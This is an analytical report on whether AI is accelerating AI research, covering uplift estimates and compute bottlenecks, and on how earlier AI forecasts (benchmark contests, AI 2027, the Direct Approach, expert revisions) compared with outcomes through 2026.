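Extending a straight line through past ECI scores assumes that the next ten points will take as long as the last ten. The Direct Approach's date forecast likewise adds a fixed yearly gain from better algorithms. If better AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms, each gain shortens the wait for the next, and both projections will underestimate the pace of progress.

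The table illustrates the size of the effect by showing how long the next ten years' worth of progress, measured at the historical rate, would take. It assumes that the current pace is twice the historical rate and doubles with every two years' worth of progress. METR's estimate implies that Anthropic made about two years' worth in the past year while its pace roughly doubled, but a single doubling is weak evidence for a rule.

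| Assumption | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Historical pace | 10 years |
| Twice the historical pace, with no further acceleration | 5 years |
| Feedback, until the pace reaches 3 times the historical rate | 3.4 years |
| Feedback, until the pace reaches 5 times the historical rate | 2.3 years |
| Feedback without a limit | 1.4 years |

Without a limit, the formula gives infinite progress soon afterwards, so it must fail at some point. That point matters a great deal, but the historical trend can't be used to estimate it.

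Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much extra research labour AI provides. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from a doubling of overall progress:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and compute growth did not change, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
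2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Researchers use up the easier ideas sooner when they work faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more labour. Cotra suggests an uplift of perhaps tenfold.

This is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The match supports her account only if the self-reports are roughly accurate.

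METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct way to measure uplift. Participants were randomly assigned one of two AI models and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The two models were released only about four months apart, so the uplift over working without AI could be much larger. But the pilot used one task with an easily measured result, and the speed-up may be much smaller for choosing what to research.

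### Compute and experiments as limits

Researchers need to run experiments to find out which ideas work, and AI cannot provide the chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

With compute fixed, ten times the labour makes software progress 3.5 times as fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. AI would still be an indirect cause, since it made the extra experiments worthwhile, but a company has only so many chips it can move into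 research.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same model to question the reported uplift. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its best AI models, because the speedup would have the same effect (7^0.55) as about 11 times the compute. It should also prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing those models, if quadrupling a team only doubles its output. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was 30% of compute or 40% of staff. Those answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, but they compare current models with GPT-5.2, so they leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave.

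Davidson (2026) takes a position between these views in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks Anthropic's acceleration counts against the idea that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in compute. The acceleration does not test the more moderate possibility that compute limits progress to several times today's pace, as in the capped rows of the table above. Many algorithmic gains may also appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the switch to transformers. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought, and that progress may or may not keep accelerating after that.

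Even full automation of AI research might not quickly produce AI that outperforms experts at everything else. Tadepalli points out that METR's evidence covers only AI research, while people with later forecasts mostly expect delays after that research is automated. An automated researcher may still need data from other fields that nobody has collected, or have to wait for results that no program can score.

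## How earlier forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of transformative AI are for dates still in the future. But forecasters have also predicted test scores, training compute and company revenue for nearer dates, many of which had passed by the end of 2026.

### How to score a forecast early

A backtest can assess a forecasting method immediately because it uses existing data. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* reports a backtest on average scores for MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. S-shaped curves predicted the scores of models with ten times as much compute as those used to fit the curves, to within 6 percentage points on average. The error grew over longer extrapolations, and curves fitted only to weak models predicted steep rises poorly. A backtest can also make a method look more accurate than it is, because whoever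 chooses the method already knows the later results.

Predictions published in advance avoid this problem. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2035 can also state what models should be able to do in 2027. If both predictions rest on the same assumptions, a large miss in 2027 is a reason to doubt the later date.

For predictions that come with probabilities, one test is calibration. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% happen. Checking this takes many predictions, and a forecaster can be well calibrated but uninformative, for example by giving the historical average every time. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. For a single yes-or-no question it is

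(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Claiming to be certain would average 0.30 and saying 50% would average 0.25, so the forecaster does best by giving an honest probability.

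### Contests on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had created the MATH set of competition problems, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. At the time, the best model solved 6.9% of MATH. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecast distributions. Models also improved somewhat faster than expected at recognizing actions in videos, but somewhat more slowly at classifying images altered to fool them.

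The record MATH score came from Google's Minerva, which appeared on the day the forecasts came due. If it had appeared a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have looked too optimistic. The longer-range forecasts were wrong in any case, since the forecasters had expected models to pass 50% only in 2025. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express. Steinhardt therefore pointed to a separate forecast without that limit, made by Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. The 2022 result was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

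Forecasters did better once they had seen the jump. Steinhardt published his own predictions in July 2022 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasts were again far too low on MMLU.

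Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters assigned to four AI results that later happened. The forecasts come from the 2022 tournament whose inputs Hadshar used. The table adds Brier scores, treating each result as a yes-or-no question. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the last result is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

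| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The comparison is harsh, though, because all four events happened, which favours whoever gave higher probabilities, and the same burst of progress led to all of them. Across all subjects, the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 questions resolved so far. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The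 superforecasters' doubts about rapid change, which had made their AI forecasts less accurate, helped them on this question.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and their views of the long-term risks. So far, then, doing well on such questions is little reason to trust someone's forecasts for the distant future.

Later contests had similar results. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, joined the institute's forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most panelists forecast lower scores, but *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score had reached 94% by September. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their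 AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for the 80% time horizon on METR's tasks at the end of 2026. Todd reports that models had reached 3 hours by April.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often predicted a pace halfway between the old and the new. He also thought of progress in percentage points gained, but low scores tend to grow by a constant ratio. A rise from 2% to 4% suggests that a score of 10% will become 20%, not 12%.

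### Grading the AI 2027 scenario

Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numerical predictions in *AI 2027* so that they could check them later. They express progress as a percentage of the predicted pace, so at 75%, changes that the scenario expects to take nine months take twelve. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a July note raised this to about 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

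The predictions behind the average varied widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading American companies were at most two months apart, rather than the predicted three to nine.

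The grade also depends on choices the graders made afterwards. Weighting the 15 predictions equally gives 75% instead of about 65%, because seven of them concern compute, which grew roughly on schedule. METR's 80% time horizon advanced at 104% of the pace in a central run of the group's model, but at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error. In August the graders dropped the test scores for mid-2025 and the compute predictions for late 2025, so part of the change since February comes from grading a different set of predictions.

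Nobody can directly observe how much AI speeds up research, so the grade for this speed-up changes whenever the estimates do. It was well behind the scenario in both gradings, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. In November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

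Some of the scenario's political and security predictions for 2026 failed. Lifland and colleagues saw no sign in August that China had merged its AI projects, and did not think the leading companies were secure against top criminal hackers.

### The Direct Approach in hindsight

Barnett's *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021) extrapolated perplexity with linear regression and projected "human-level" performance within a decade, though he did not present this as his overall view. Perplexity itself turned out to be fairly easy to predict. In early 2021, 26 forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on WikiText-103 be* (2021) with a perplexity of 15.5 for February 2023, and the result was 14.8, a difference of about 0.05 nats. The weak part of Barnett's forecast was its estimate of human-level perplexity. Experiments by Shlegeris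 and colleagues suggest that models had already passed human level by 2019.

One can check the Direct Approach's projection of compute. The table extends the middle values of the 2023 projection by three years. The later evidence is the reported compute of GPT-6 Astra and two estimates of yearly efficiency gains at equal loss, 2.1× from Gundlach and colleagues and 2.8× from Ho and colleagues.

| | Projected for 2026 | Later evidence |
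|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training run | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP | Nearly 10^27 FLOP |
| Efficiency gain since 2023 | 6× | 9× to 22× |
| Effective compute | 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 0.9 to 2.2 × 10^28 FLOP |

Compute grew more slowly than projected and efficiency probably grew faster, so the two errors roughly cancel. This comparison is imprecise because reinforcement learning may account for part of GPT-6 Astra's compute and the efficiency estimates come from earlier years. Compute also grew unevenly. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's best guess was that no training run had used substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which was then a year old.

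Epoch AI's trend predicted compute better than the superforecasters' judgment did. If spending had grown as slowly as the superforecasters expected in 2022, and chips had improved as Epoch AI assumed, the largest training run of 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about an eighth of the reported figure. Epoch AI's projection was too high by a factor of less than three.

On the higher estimate of effective compute, the largest runs would still need to grow about 13,000-fold to reach 2.8 × 10^32 FLOP, the central requirement from the refitted scaling law. Epoch AI's downward adjustment lowers the requirement to about 90 times current effective compute, which would take two more years to reach at the projected pace.

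None of this tests the requirement itself, because an upper bound is very hard to refute. The bound would hold if transformative AI arrived in 2027 with far less compute, though it would be too loose to be useful. It would also hold if transformative AI had not arrived by 2030 and training runs were still below the bound. Only a run above the bound that failed to produce transformative AI would count against it, and on the simplified projection that can't happen before about 2031. Even then, a defender could point out that Epoch AI called the bound soft, or raise it by several orders of magnitude by choosing a longer text or a lower slowdown factor.

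The date forecast is easier to score, but the result so far is weak evidence. The interactive model gave only about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025. Even if it gave a 20% chance by the end of 2026, and transformative AI does not arrive by then, its Brier score for that question would be 0.04, barely worse than the score of 0 for a forecast that ruled it out.

### How forecasters revised themselves

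The table lists some revisions made during 2026.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Earlier forecast | Revised forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Time horizon at the end of 2026 | 24 hours (January) | Over 100 hours (March) | Results of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Kokotajlo | Median date for the Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (April) | November 2027 (August) | AI's help to programmers, revenue, grading of *AI 2027* |
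| Lifland | AI that replaces programmers (August) or the best researchers (November) | January 2030 for programmers | Likely in 2027 for researchers | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | 2031 | About 2028 (November) | AI speeding up research |

Cotra based her January forecast on the long-run trend in time horizons, which implied a little under 20 hours by December, and went somewhat higher in case the recent pace was faster. Her 80th percentile was 40 hours. In March, seven weeks later, she thought the forecast was much too low. METR's latest doubling time implies about 68 hours at the end of the year, which is well above her January forecast but below her March one. However, METR has too few long tasks to measure such horizons well.

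In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra checked ten other predictions in August. In January she had given each of five tasks an 80% chance of being done by AI within the year, and each of five harder tasks a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem. It had arguably done one of the harder ones, producing mathematics worthy of a top journal, but was nowhere near organizing a wedding for 100 guests. Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. If her probabilities were right, we would expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, so the count doesn't yet show that they were too low.

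The AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later over the course of 2025, then earlier in 2026. Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should make it now. The size of the November revision is more worrying. In August, Lifland and colleagues were somewhat encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. In November they changed their forecasts sharply in response to a single report, so the agreement between the methods had made the dates look more secure than they were.

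In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) described the November revisions as a response to AI speeding up AI research. If several groups revised their forecasts mainly because of the same evidence, their agreement adds little to that evidence.

Some revisions were towards slower progress. In August 2025 ryan_greenblatt wrote that the year of very fast progress he had considered plausible had not happened. Such a year might have produced a model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later.

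### Whether the errors run in one direction

The next table sets some of these forecasts beside others that have come due.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
| Hypermind: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | About 68% | Too slow |
| Metaculus: WikiText-103 perplexity, February 2023 | 15.5 | 14.8 | Slightly too slow |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too fast |
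| AI Digest survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% | Too fast |
| Todd: FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September | Too slow |
| Todd: LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% a year early | Too slow |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2024: AI solves a famous open mathematical problem | About 2054 | 2026 | Too slow |
| *Situational Awareness*: AI revenue of a leading company, mid-2026 | $100 billion a year | About $65 billion in September | Too fast |

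*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, analyses the AI Digest survey, whose respondents were too optimistic about SWE-bench but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A commenter on *How did Leopold do*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, called revenue the essay's clearest miss.

Most of the large errors were underestimates of progress, particularly in mathematics. Todd had given only a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of that kind by the end of 2027. Forecasters who overestimated progress on a test usually missed by less. Both SWE-bench forecasts started from a score of at least 70%, which left little room for error in either direction.

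Extrapolation has a better record than individual judgment, with some exceptions. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that continued the current trend, and the group's median forecast did not clearly beat it. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favored the rule. In AI, extrapolation has failed when the pace of progress changed. In 2021 the MATH benchmark had almost no trend to extend, and extending the long-run trend in time horizons gave forecasts for 2026 that were too low. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works best on tasks that AI can already do with minimal competence, and badly underestimates progress on tasks that it can't yet do.

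The choice of forecasts can reverse the whole picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five it had settled by September, one was right, the Olympiad gold medal, and four were too fast:

- Geoffrey Hinton's, that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Dario Amodei's, that it would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
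- Sam Altman's, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

Famous forecasts are not a representative sample, because confident predictions of rapid change attract attention. The annual State of AI Report provides a more complete record by grading every prediction it makes. Of the 69 it made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Whether 48% fully correct is a good result depends on the probabilities assigned to the predictions, which are not given. The rate would show excellent calibration if each prediction had been given an even chance, but poor calibration if all of them had been considered certain.

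Todd found that company leaders had predicted only slightly faster progress than occurred over the previous 18 months. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is still open. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave it around a 6% chance of coming true.

Selection also distorts the record of forecasts that proved too slow. Researchers build tests that current models fail, developers work to improve on them, and contest organizers choose questions about the tests that people are watching. Cotra notes that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow concern tasks of this kind, while several of the famous failures concern jobs and workplaces. Revenue has mostly exceeded predictions,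 but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Because transformative AI means a change in the world, a long run of underestimated test scores is weaker evidence that it will come early than it first appears.
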